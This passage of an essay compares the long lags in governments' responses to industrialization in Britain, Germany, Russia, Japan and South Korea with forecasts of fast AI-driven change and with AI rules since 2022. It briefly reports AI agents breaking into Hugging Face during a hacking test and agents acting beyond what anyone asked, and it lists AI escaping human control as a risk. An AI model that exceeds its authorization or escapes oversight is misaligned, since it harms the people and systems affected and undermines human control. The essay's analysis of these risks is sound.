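| Women and children in mines | 1842, royal commission reports | 1842 | 1850, inspectors start going underground | 0 | 8 |
| Children in small workshops | 1843, royal commission reports | 1867 | 1871, factory inspectors take over | 24 | 28 |
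| Factory boilers | 1864, compensation bill | 1882 | 1901, regular examinations become compulsory | 18 | 37 |

The median lag was 18 years to the first law and 37 years to an effective remedy, so the first law often came only about halfway through. These nine cases are not a random sample, and leaving out the handloom weavers, who never got a remedy, makes the state look quicker than it was. Unrest isn't in the table because it had no single remedy. Police forces, better wages and the right to vote may all have reduced it.

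Different dates would change the results a great deal, making the longest lag between two and a half and three and a half times the shortest in all three cases. For children in textile mills, starting the count in 1816 cuts the lag from 52 years to 20. For emigrant ships, the lag could be 15 years, from 1827 to the act of 1842, or 52, from 1803 to 1855. The shorter figure is hard to defend, because typhus killed thousands of Irish emigrants on the way to Canada in 1847, when the 1842 act was already in force. For the vote, the lag could be 46 years, from the Charter to the act of 1884, or 138, from the Westminster reformers of 1780 to 1918.

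The comparison between earlier and later problems is more reliable than the individual figures. Apart from the vote, the problems that became public after 1825 took between 8 and 37 years to remedy, while the three earlier ones took between 52 and 67. By then Parliament had inspectors, commissions and death records, which probably helped. It also had more voters to please and a richer country to tax, so these tools don't explain the whole difference. They didn't help while politicians were unwilling to use them, and children in small workshops waited 24 years for a first law.

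## Did countries that industrialized faster cope better or worse?

Countries that industrialized after Britain could copy its inspectors, commissions and sewers, but they had less time to do so because their industries grew faster. Their experience is the closest thing to a historical test of whether speed makes a cluster of problems harder to handle.

The growth rates below are rounded estimates for industry as a whole, except in South Korea, where they cover only manufacturing. Child labour laws are dated from when they had officials to enforce them, and the vote from when more than half of men had it.

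| Country | Yearly growth of industrial output | Child labour law with enforcement | No-fault accident compensation | Vote for most men | Main unrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 3% (1801–51) | 1833 | 1897 | 1884 | Chartism, 1838–48 |
| Germany | 4% (1870–1913) | 1854 in parts of Prussia; 1878 everywhere | 1884 | 1871 | Revolutions of 1848 and 1918 |
| United States | 5% (1870–1913) | 1867 in Massachusetts; 1938 nationwide | From 1910, state by state | By the 1840s, white men only in most states | Railway strikes of 1877 and 1894 |
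| Japan | 5% (1885–1913) | 1916 | 1916 | 1925 | Rice riots, 1918 |
| Russia | 5–6% (1885–1913) | 1884 | 1903 | 1917 | Revolutions of 1905 and 1917 |
| South Korea | 16% (1960–80) | 1953, but with little enforcement before the 1970s | 1964 | 1948, under military rule for much of 1961–87 | Gwangju uprising, 1980; strikes of 1987 |

Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, in 14 years at 5%, and in less than five at 16%. Towns also grew faster in some of the countries that industrialized later. The urban share of the population rose from 36% to 60% in Germany between 1871 and 1910, and from 28% to 74% in South Korea between 1960 and 1990. Definitions of a town differ, but a change as large as South Korea's took about a century in England and Wales.

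Countries that grew faster did not consistently reform faster or slower. Russia and the United States grew at about the same rate, but only Russia had a revolution. Russian workers had a right to accident compensation seven years before New York passed the first modern American compensation law.

The lag in responding to child labour barely shrank in countries that industrialized later. In Prussia, 26 years passed between an official complaint about factory children in 1828 and the first inspectors in 1854. The gap was 25 years in Russia, from a commission in 1859 to 1884, and 34 in Japan, from the first official studies in 1882 to 1916. Massachusetts passed its first law on factory children in 1836 and took 31 years to appoint an official to enforce one. Britain took 20 or 52 years, depending on the starting date. The later countries could copy a working model, but this saved them less time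 than we might expect.

### Germany: early insurance, late protection

Prussia, the largest German state, limited child labour while it still had little industry. In 1828 a general reported that the factory districts of the Rhineland could not supply enough fit recruits, and the king told his ministers to look into it. Historians doubt that the army's needs were the main motive. Prussia required children to attend school, and those working in mills were missing lessons.

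Prussia's 1839 rule banned children under nine from working in factories and mines and limited those under 16 to ten hours a day. Britain already had salaried inspectors by then, but Prussia left enforcement to local police and school officials, who did little. It repeated the mistake Parliament had made in 1802 and 1819. An 1853 law raised the minimum age to 12 in stages and allowed the government to appoint inspectors, but only three districts got one. Inspection became compulsory throughout Germany in 1878.

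Germany was much quicker to insure workers. Under a law of 1871, an injured factory worker could usually claim damages only by proving that the employer or a manager was at fault. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor, replaced this with compulsory insurance, as part of three laws:

| Law | Who paid | What workers received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sickness, 1883 | Workers two-thirds, employers one-third | Medical care, and half pay for up to 13 weeks |
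| Accidents, 1884 | Employers | Up to two-thirds of the worker's wages from the fourteenth week |
| Old age and disability, 1889 | Workers and employers equally, with a state subsidy | A small pension from the age of 70, or earlier for disability |

Bismarck wanted the insurance laws to win workers away from the Social Democrats, whose organizations he had banned in 1878. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's suggestion that a well-organized working class may get money instead of power. German men could vote for the national parliament, but it did not choose the chancellor. The tactic did not work. The Social Democrats won 9% of the vote in 1877, 20% in 1890 and 35% in 1912, though they might have grown faster without the laws.

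Bismarck also resisted stricter factory inspection, which he saw as interference with employers. Germany therefore compensated workers for accidents more readily than it prevented them. Parliament did not ban most factory work by children under 13, or limit women to 11 hours a day, until after he left office in 1890.

In 1892, a cholera epidemic killed about 8,600 people in Hamburg, more than one in every hundred inhabitants. The city had access to a remedy, sand filtration, but pumped its drinking water unfiltered from the river Elbe. Neighbouring Altona took its water from further downstream, below Hamburg's sewers, but filtered it through sand and had a far lower death rate. One group of tenements on the Hamburg side of the border used Altona's water and escaped the epidemic. The contrast closely resembled John Snow's earlier comparison of London households with different water suppliers.

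By then Hamburg's leaders had good reason to know that unfiltered river water was dangerous. The German doctor Robert Koch had identified the cholera bacterium in 1884, and the law had required London's water companies to filter river water since the 1850s. But Hamburg governed itself, and only a small minority of its residents could vote for the city's assembly. Property owners and merchants argued for years over the cost of filters, and construction began only in 1891. When cholera arrived, officials waited several days to announce it, partly because quarantine would stop the port's trade. The city then rushed to finish the filters, which opened in May 1893.

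No other large German city had a comparable epidemic that year. Life expectancy in Germany rose from about 37 years in the 1870s to about 47 in the first decade of the twentieth century, while the towns were growing very quickly. In England it had barely changed between the 1840s and the 1860s. Death rates could evidently fall during rapid urban growth once doctors and engineers knew more and most cities acted on that knowledge.

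### Russia: strict factory laws and no vote

A Russian law of 1882 banned factory work under the age of 12, when the limit in Britain was still ten. It limited children aged 12 to 14 to eight hours a day and set up an inspectorate. After a large strike at the Morozov cotton mill in 1885, the government regulated fines and required employers to pay wages in cash. Textile strikes in St Petersburg led to an 1897 law that limited adults, including men, to eleven and a half hours a day, which on paper went further than British law.

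But workers had no legal way to press for better conditions, because strikes and trade unions were illegal and Russia had no national parliament. In place of unions, the Moscow police sponsored workers' associations that they could control. A priest named Georgy Gapon ran a similar association in St Petersburg. In January 1905 he led a march to the Winter Palace with a petition for an eight-hour day, free trade unions and an assembly elected by universal suffrage. Troops fired on the marchers and killed well over a hundred people.

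Strikes spread across the country. Factory inspectors recorded nearly 2.9 million strikers that year in a workforce of about 1.7 million, because they counted many people more than once. A general strike in October forced Tsar Nicholas II to promise civil liberties and an elected parliament, the Duma. The government legalized trade unions in 1906 but later closed many of them. In 1907, with order restored, it rewrote the electoral law to favour landowners. These reversals gave workers good reason to distrust the tsar's concessions.

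The Russian government still introduced sickness and accident insurance similar to Germany's in 1912, two months after troops killed striking miners at the Lena goldfields. Conditions in the capital remained bad. St Petersburg grew from about 1.3 million people in 1897 to over 2 million in 1914 without a proper sewer system, and cholera returned in 1908.

In early 1917 bread shortages brought crowds into the streets of the capital, soldiers refused to suppress them, and the tsar abdicated. The Bolsheviks seized power that autumn. All adults could vote in the elections that followed, but the Bolsheviks closed the elected assembly after one day.

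Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes Russia's industrialization as interacting with repression, weak representation, war and an already fragile state. He treats Russia as an illustration rather than a basis for prediction, which is more careful than citing this history as a warning about rapid technological change, as writers sometimes do.

That caution is justified, because factory and mine workers made up only about 2% of Russia's population, and peasants who wanted more land were a much larger source of unrest. Both revolutions came during wars that were going badly, against Japan in 1905 and Germany in 1917. Rapid industrial growth mattered mainly because it put hundreds of thousands of workers with serious grievances in the capital, close to the government. The lack of political rights better explains why strikes over pay so often turned into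 confrontations with the state.

### Borrowed laws in Japan and South Korea

Japanese officials began to study factory legislation in 1882, when the country had few factories. They hoped to avoid the class conflict they saw in Europe. Employers replied that the traditional bond between masters and workers made such laws unnecessary. In 1903 an official survey described long hours, night shifts and disease in the textile mills, where most workers were young women living in company dormitories. The Factory Law of 1911 set a minimum age of 12 and limited the workday to 12 hours for women and for children under 15. It took effect only in 1916, and the mills could keep employing women and children on night shifts until 1929.

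Japan thus planned ahead but did not overcome employers' opposition. In 1918 the price of rice soared, and at least a million people joined riots that brought down the government. In 1925 parliament gave the vote to all men aged 25 and over and passed a harsh law against radical movements.

South Korea already had labour laws and universal suffrage before its manufacturing grew rapidly. Its Labour Standards Act of 1953 set a minimum age of 13 and an eight-hour day, but employers widely ignored it. Jeon Tae-il, a young garment worker in Seoul, spent months reporting illegal hours in workshops full of teenage girls, with little result. In November 1970 he set himself on fire at a protest demanding that the government enforce the law.

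Public health went much better. South Korea's life expectancy rose from about 55 years in 1960 to about 72 in 1990, because the country could use vaccines, antibiotics and modern water treatment from the start. The government made health insurance compulsory for large firms in 1977 and extended it to everyone by 1989. Political rights came more slowly. The army killed many people when it suppressed the Gwangju uprising in 1980, and direct presidential elections returned only after the mass protests of 1987.

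### Did later countries insure workers at an earlier stage?

*Prerequisites Versus Diffusion* (Collier and Messick, 1975) provides the broadest evidence on whether countries adopted social security programmes after reaching a certain level of development or because they copied one another. It covers 59 countries that controlled their own domestic policy and records when each adopted its first programme, usually insurance or compensation for injuries at work.

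A country's level of development alone explained little about when it adopted its first social security programme. Farming employed 9% of Britain's workers when it adopted one in 1897, and 91% of Saudi Arabia's when it did the same. Income per head at adoption ranged from $19 in Ethiopia to $596 in the United States, in prices from about 1930.

Later adopters tended to be less developed when they acted. The year of adoption had a correlation of 0.61 with the share of workers in farming, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in that share. This supports the idea that countries could act before they had as much industry as Britain.

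But the earliest adopters followed the opposite pattern. Among countries that acted by 1901, the more developed ones tended to act later, with a correlation of −0.49. Germany acted first, 14 years before Britain, which was richer and more industrial. Removing both countries left the result almost unchanged. Gaston Rimlinger offers one explanation in *Welfare Policy and Industrialization*, where he wrote that a new policy of protection has to be justified. In countries with a strong liberal tradition, many people believed that the poor should look after themselves. Germany and Austria had less of this tradition and a longer history of paternal government.

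Adoption seems to have spread by region from 1908 to 1922. Russia, Spain, Bulgaria and the other remaining European countries all acted in that period, although some were very poor.

There is good evidence that governments learned from one another. Collier and Messick note that Austria copied even technical details from Germany, and that German and Belgian schemes greatly influenced the British politician David Lloyd George. In 1911 the US Commissioner of Labor published a 2,749-page study of European systems.

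Learning was probably only one reason for early adoption. Leaders of poorer countries wanted to look modern, social security contributions were an easy tax to collect, and insurance could weaken the labour movement. A government could therefore adopt insurance before many workers needed it. The date of a first law is also a poor measure of how well the programme worked. In parts of Latin America, payments were often late and officials took bribes.

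The study measures how developed countries were when they adopted insurance, not how quickly they were developing. A slow-growing country and a fast-growing one could adopt it at the same level of development, but the fast-growing one would have had fewer years to prepare. The study is therefore better evidence that remedies spread than that governments kept up with rapid change.

### Ogburn's cultural lag

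The American sociologist William Ogburn proposed the best-known general theory of why societies fall behind their technology. According to *Sociology and Scientism*, he earned his doctorate in 1911 with a statistical study of child labour laws, and he introduced the phrase "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He divided culture into material things, such as machines and buildings, and the customs, laws and institutions people use to adapt to them. He argued that material things usually change first, and that the laws and customs follow after a delay that can last many years.

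Ogburn tested the idea on industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence. The employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, been careless, or been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Compensation laws let injured workers collect payment without a lawsuit over fault.

Ogburn estimated that compensation laws came 45 to 65 years, or about half a century, after they were needed. He put the end of this lag at about 1915, because most industrial states had such laws by then. Nobody had counted early accidents, so he applied a recent rate of one death per thousand workers to the roughly 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870, which gave 3,500 deaths a year. He thought this was already enough to justify a compensation law, and placed the start of the lag between 1850 and 1870.

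The starting date is the weakest part of this method, because it depends on how many deaths Ogburn thought a society should tolerate. Starting from 1884, when Germany passed its accident law, would cut the American lag to 31 years. The response lags for Britain depend less on this kind of judgement, because they start from a public record.

In *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, Osborne objects that Ogburn assumed the parts of a society ought to fit together and that change leads to progress. She also criticizes his vague terms, weak account of causes and selective use of examples. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* explains that the idea of cultural lag remained popular despite similar criticism because it let social scientists take sides on political issues while appearing to make neutral measurements.

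Accident law raises another problem. Courts created some of the common law's harshest rules in response to industry, whereas Ogburn described the common law as an old system that had survived into new conditions. Witt's *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910* traces the American rule on injuries caused by fellow workers mainly to a Massachusetts case of 1842, in which a railway engineer sued after a switchman's mistake derailed his train. The court ruled against him, reasoning that he had accepted the ordinary risks of the job in exchange for his wages. The law had therefore changed in employers' favour soon after railways arrived.

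Witt argues that a legal rule cannot be deduced from what an economy "needs". He links the old rules to a belief that skilled workers controlled their own work and were responsible for its dangers. Compensation became more acceptable in the early 1900s, as managers took control of the work. The *Compendium on Workmen's Compensation* (1973), from the National Commission on State Workmen's Compensation Laws, puts more weight on ruthless competition, which left industrialists with little concern for workers' safety.

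Courts also delayed workers' compensation. New York's highest court struck down the state's 1910 compensation law the following year, and the state had to amend its constitution before passing another in 1913. Elsewhere reform moved quickly once it started, and by the end of the decade 39 other states had compensation laws.

Ogburn recognized that conflict could cause delay. He noted that compensation laws helped one group, while legislators represented everyone, including those who would bear the cost. His idea describes the years when workers had little protection reasonably well, but it does not explain how long they lasted. For that we need to know who opposed the remedy and how much power they had.

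### What can six countries show about speed?

Six countries are too few to separate the effect of speed from everything else that differed between them. Even if the outcome depended only on whether a country grew rapidly, had an elected government and lost a war, there would be eight possible combinations, more than the number of countries.

War is probably the most serious complication. Russia's monarchy fell in 1917 and Germany's in 1918, although Germany had better social insurance, higher wages and much more experience with elections. If the First World War had ended in 1915, both monarchies might have survived, and Russia would look less like a warning about rapid growth.

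The type of government also affected which problems got attention. Bismarck could introduce insurance early partly because he did not depend on a liberal majority that opposed it, but he could block factory inspection for the same reason. Democracies also differed in their ability to run large programmes. *Why Not Equal Protection* points out that Britain had a strong civil service by the early twentieth century, while American reformers were still trying to stop politicians from giving government jobs to their supporters. This helps explain why the United States adopted national social security 39 years after Britain, although the two countries were equally rich.

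Germany, Japan and South Korea could see what factories and crowded towns had done elsewhere and borrow remedies. Their experience therefore makes rapid growth look easier to manage than it would be for a country going first. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, argue that governments usually have to improvise because the effects of new technology are hard to predict, and that the ability to govern well develops slowly. Later industrializers had less need to improvise, but they still had to train inspectors and persuade employers to obey them. That helps explain why South Korea could copy a vaccine programme much faster than it could enforce an eight-hour day.

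The comparison provides decent evidence that fast growth did not make disaster inevitable, and that knowing the remedy did not guarantee a quick response. South Korea industrialized much faster than Russia, yet its people lived far longer by the end of the period. Hamburg was slow to act on its water and Japan on its night shifts, even though the remedies were known.

The range of speeds is also narrow. Before 1914, industry in the countries that industrialized later grew less than twice as fast as Britain's had in the first half of the nineteenth century. South Korea's grew about five times as fast, but 27 years still passed between 1960 and the strikes of 1987.

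## How much faster could AI bring its problems, and can the response keep up?

Some researchers expect AI to bring change at ten times the historical pace or more, which would be even faster than South Korea's industrialization. No society has changed that fast, so the case for it depends on forecasts about AI and scientific research.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into ten years or less. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, so technology advances very rapidly.

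Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and running a model of a given ability was getting about ten times cheaper each year, so companies could run about 25 times as many copies each year. This made little difference to total research effort while AI did only a small part of it. But they think AI systems will probably be able to do as much research as all human researchers within two decades, and perhaps within one. From then on, total research effort would grow several-fold every year.

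More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress, because the easy discoveries run out and people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce, in that time, what would take a century at the recent rate of progress. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because laboratories, equipment and trials would hold research back.

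| | Growth factor per year | Growth factor over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human researchers | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| Needed for a century in a decade, basic model | 1.9 | 600 |
| Needed after allowing for physical experiments | 2.5 | 10,000 |
| Conservative forecast for AI, after it matches human researchers | 5 | 10 million |
| Aggressive forecast | 25 | 100 trillion |

The conservative forecast assumes that the largest training runs stop growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. It is still a thousand times the higher requirement.

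The allowance for physical experiments is a guess, which makes it the weakest number in the table. If a field depends on drug trials that take years, a thousand times as much thinking may achieve little. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers would design far better experiments, and that fast progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could make up for slow progress elsewhere. But a century of progress in mathematics would change most people's lives much less than a century of progress in medicine. Averaging across fields therefore makes the forecast more likely to come true, but a less useful guide to how much society would change.

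They expect the explosion to bring many large problems in quick succession:

- AI systems that escape human control
- new weapons, such as engineered diseases and swarms of tiny drones
- rulers who use automated armies and officials to seize power or keep it permanently
- disputes over the rights of AI systems that may be conscious
- a scramble for resources in space
- competition that rewards the most reckless countries and companies
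- persuasion powerful enough to damage public debate

They also expect great wealth and better tools for making decisions, if governments manage the change well.

People and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. Politicians would still serve terms of several years, and treaties would take years to negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. The Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

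Advanced AI might help with all this, but some of the problems could arrive before that help does. For example, a group that used AI to take over a government would also control the AI that might have helped remove the group from power.

### What the economists' statement claims

On 13 July 2026, a group of economists and AI researchers published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". The press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. By the end of the week the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

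The statement says AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and could bring large-scale job losses as well as much higher living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of this change and build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people.

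It gives no probabilities, no dates beyond the ten years and no specific policies. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions. This vagueness helped it attract people who usually disagree, such as Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right. The signatures are good evidence that many economists take the possibility of very fast change seriously, but not that they expect it.

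Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, went further in the press release, saying that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may allow only a few years. Korinek is an economics professor on leave at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that they expect the change to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which both changed the world.

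The process of bringing AI into use can be divided into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when most law firms use the tool. A better model speeds up only the first stage. Firms still have to build reliable products, staff have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws may have to change. Prospect mentions hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which took much longer than expected because so many unusual things happen on roads.

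In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* added that giving people access to AI is not the same as diffusion. OpenAI had offered users of its chatbot ChatGPT "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, switched to thinking automatically when a question called for it. Some of the delay had come from users having to select a thinking model from a menu, and that barrier fell quickly once the choice was automatic. Hospitals and courts are unlikely to change how they work that easily.

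Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself with little human help. They doubt that even this would bring sudden change, because a system can't remove legal and organizational barriers by improving its own design. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster improvement in models from faster change in society. In a 2026 Persuasion interview (*Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*), Narayanan still expected the main effects to take decades.

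Slow adoption gives much less protection against misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organization to adopt AI. Two months later, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Capability, use and jobs in 2026

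The two forecasts are partly about different things, since AI can improve quickly while society changes slowly. So we need separate evidence on what AI can do, how much firms use it and what has happened to jobs.

AI capability has grown even faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse described. In early 2025 they reported that the length of tasks AI completes about half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need, was doubling about every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the doubling time at about four months and the company's best model at 16 hours or more. METR, the research group that developed the measure, considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

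These figures do not show that AI can replace researchers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive numbers, and writing code is only part of research. An August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main work, concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they are closer to real research than a set of well-defined tasks is.

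Developers can also decide to slow down, and forecasts that extend past trends leave out such decisions. Parekh (2026) notes in *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that OpenAI had paused training twice since July after its agents did things nobody had asked for.

Use by firms has spread more slowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms in a national US Census Bureau survey used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50–60% used AI. Of all the firms using AI, 57% used it in only three functions or fewer.

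Figures for individuals are very different. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that almost 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as an adopter, so this is a poor measure of how far work has changed. The census figure is the better guide to the economy, and the adoption it shows is not especially slow by historical standards. Power looms wove only 10% of British cotton cloth in 1820, eighteen years after Horrocks's patent, although a share of output is a stricter measure than a share of firms.

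The effect on jobs is small, or at least hard to detect. The survey analysed by Bonney and colleagues found AI-related cuts in employment at only 2% of firms. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research compared workers by how much of their work AI could affect. Since 2022 the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

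The main evidence of harm concerns young people. A study of US payroll records, updated in August 2026, finds that employment among 22–25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The update describes its findings as patterns, not proof that AI caused them. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarizes research that gives reasons to doubt that AI is the cause. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another study found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring.

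Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they differed most for the jobs most often called at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds that exposed occupations may differ from others in other ways, including how many people they hired during the pandemic. The Danish result is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI has already hurt young workers, because it compares firms that promoted AI with firms that did not.

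So far, the evidence on capability favours the fast view, while the evidence on firms and jobs favours the slow one. Neither view has been fully tested, because MacAskill and Moorhouse predict explosive progress only after AI matches human researchers, which has not happened, and less than four years of data cannot confirm a forecast about decades.

Some problems will probably also arrive faster than others. Hospitals, courts and large firms adopt AI slowly because they are cautious and closely regulated, so problems that depend on their adopting it should arrive more gradually. Cyberattacks and accidents inside AI companies don't depend on those institutions, so they could arrive faster.

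### What if a fifth of the response cannot be sped up?

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that a problem once took 30 years to develop and governments took 30 years to deal with it. AI now brings the same change ten times faster, in 3 years. Governments can speed up steps such as collecting evidence and drafting laws, but not waiting for an election, building infrastructure or winning people's trust. If the fixed steps made up a fifth of the original 30 years, the response would take at least 6 years, even if everything else took no time.

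More realistically, the other steps might run ten times faster:

response time = 30 × (fixed share + (1 − fixed share) ÷ 10)

With a fixed share of 20%, that gives 6 years for the fixed steps and 2.4 for the rest, or 8.4 years in total.

| Fixed share | Years if the other steps take no time | Years if the other steps run ten times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 3 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 3 | 5.7 |
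| 20% | 6 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 12 | 13.8 |

Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up part of a process helps less and less, because the rest takes up a growing share of the time. The response can finish within 3 years only if the fixed share is 10% or less and the other steps take almost no time.

The speed of the driver matters as much as the fixed share. If AI changed society only twice as fast as before, the same change would take 15 years, and even a response with a fixed share of 40% would finish in time. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments in this example could cope without becoming much quicker.

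The example also assumes that the steps happen one after another and begin only when the problem does. A government could hold an election while engineers were building, which would shorten the fixed part. It could also start before the problem does. If the fixed steps take 6 years and the problem takes 3 to develop, starting 3 years early would let the response finish in time, provided the other steps fit into the same 6 years.

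### How quickly have governments acted since 2022?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The table shows how long afterwards some of the main rules took effect or are due to:

| Measure | Takes effect | Time since ChatGPT's release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, bans on certain uses | February 2025 | 2 years 2 months |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
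| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 3 years 1 month |
| White House accord (voluntary) | September 2026 | 3 years 10 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 4 years 1 month |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | December 2027 | 5 years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028 | 5 years 8 months |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, with a further year for AI in regulated products. But the technical standards that companies needed were late, and several countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days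 before the deadline, postponed the duties. Liu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Passing the law took about 40 months, and preparing to apply its main duties will take about another 40. The delay for uses such as hiring is 16 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow sixteenfold during that delay.

American states acted faster by requiring less of developers. California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and has protected employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties and takes effect in January 2027, though developers must register from November 2026. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk systems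 in 2024 but postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues in *Slippery slop* (2026) that this repeats the mistake of letting Meta, the owner of Facebook, oversee itself. Meta began doing so in similar ways around 2018, and jury trials almost a decade later revealed that it had concealed evidence of harm to children and teenagers.

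Khan also points out that AI companies already face laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices, and that several judges have let lawsuits go ahead. This is an advantage over the 1830s, when Parliament had to invent factory inspection before anyone could enforce a limit on working hours. But lawsuits usually come after the harm and can take years.

All these measures are quick compared with the 37 years Britain typically took to reach an effective remedy in the nineteenth century. But the British figure counts the years until a remedy worked, while the table mostly shows when duties begin. The EU's high-risk rules could easily turn out like the Factory Act of 1819, which set limits that hardly anyone enforced.

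### Could AI speed up the response?

AI could help officials summarize evidence, draft rules, compare thousands of consultation responses and find suspicious patterns in company records. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could also forecast the effects of policies and help rival countries find agreements that both would accept. But governments would have to be ready to use it, and in 2025 British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best publicly available models. Even with good tools, the gain might be small, because the steps that AI can shorten were often not the slow ones during industrialization. The royal commission on factories reported within about three months in 1833, while arguments over who should pay for sewers lasted decades, and ratepayers would still have to agree to pay even if AI calculated the cost.

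### Acting before the evidence is complete

If some steps take a fixed time, waiting for proof can make the response too late, as Korinek argues. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits of advanced AI to a 20% chance of getting them all. Once one of them had won, it would have little reason to share.

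Governments may also wait for evidence that nobody is collecting. Liu notes that employment statistics record whether someone has a job, but generally not which of their tasks a machine has taken over. For example, warehouse robots could take over moving goods while workers kept packing them, and the number of jobs might not change for years.

The economist John Cochrane, quoted by Axios, thinks policymakers who act now will do so "before they have any idea what they're doing". He is glad that nobody steered the development of the steam engine, and he blames attempts to steer nuclear power for destroying it. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the economists' statement, replied that companies are already steering AI towards replacing people. Steam engines did develop without much interference, but their boilers exploded and killed people for decades. Parliament could have required regular boiler examinations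 much earlier without deciding what kind of engine to build.

His argument is stronger for detailed rules. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them while negotiating the rest. A poor early agreement could also last for decades. To show why early agreements matter, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major treaty on outer space has stayed effectively unchanged for almost 60 years. Liu describes the problem as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects and hardest to control once they are clear.

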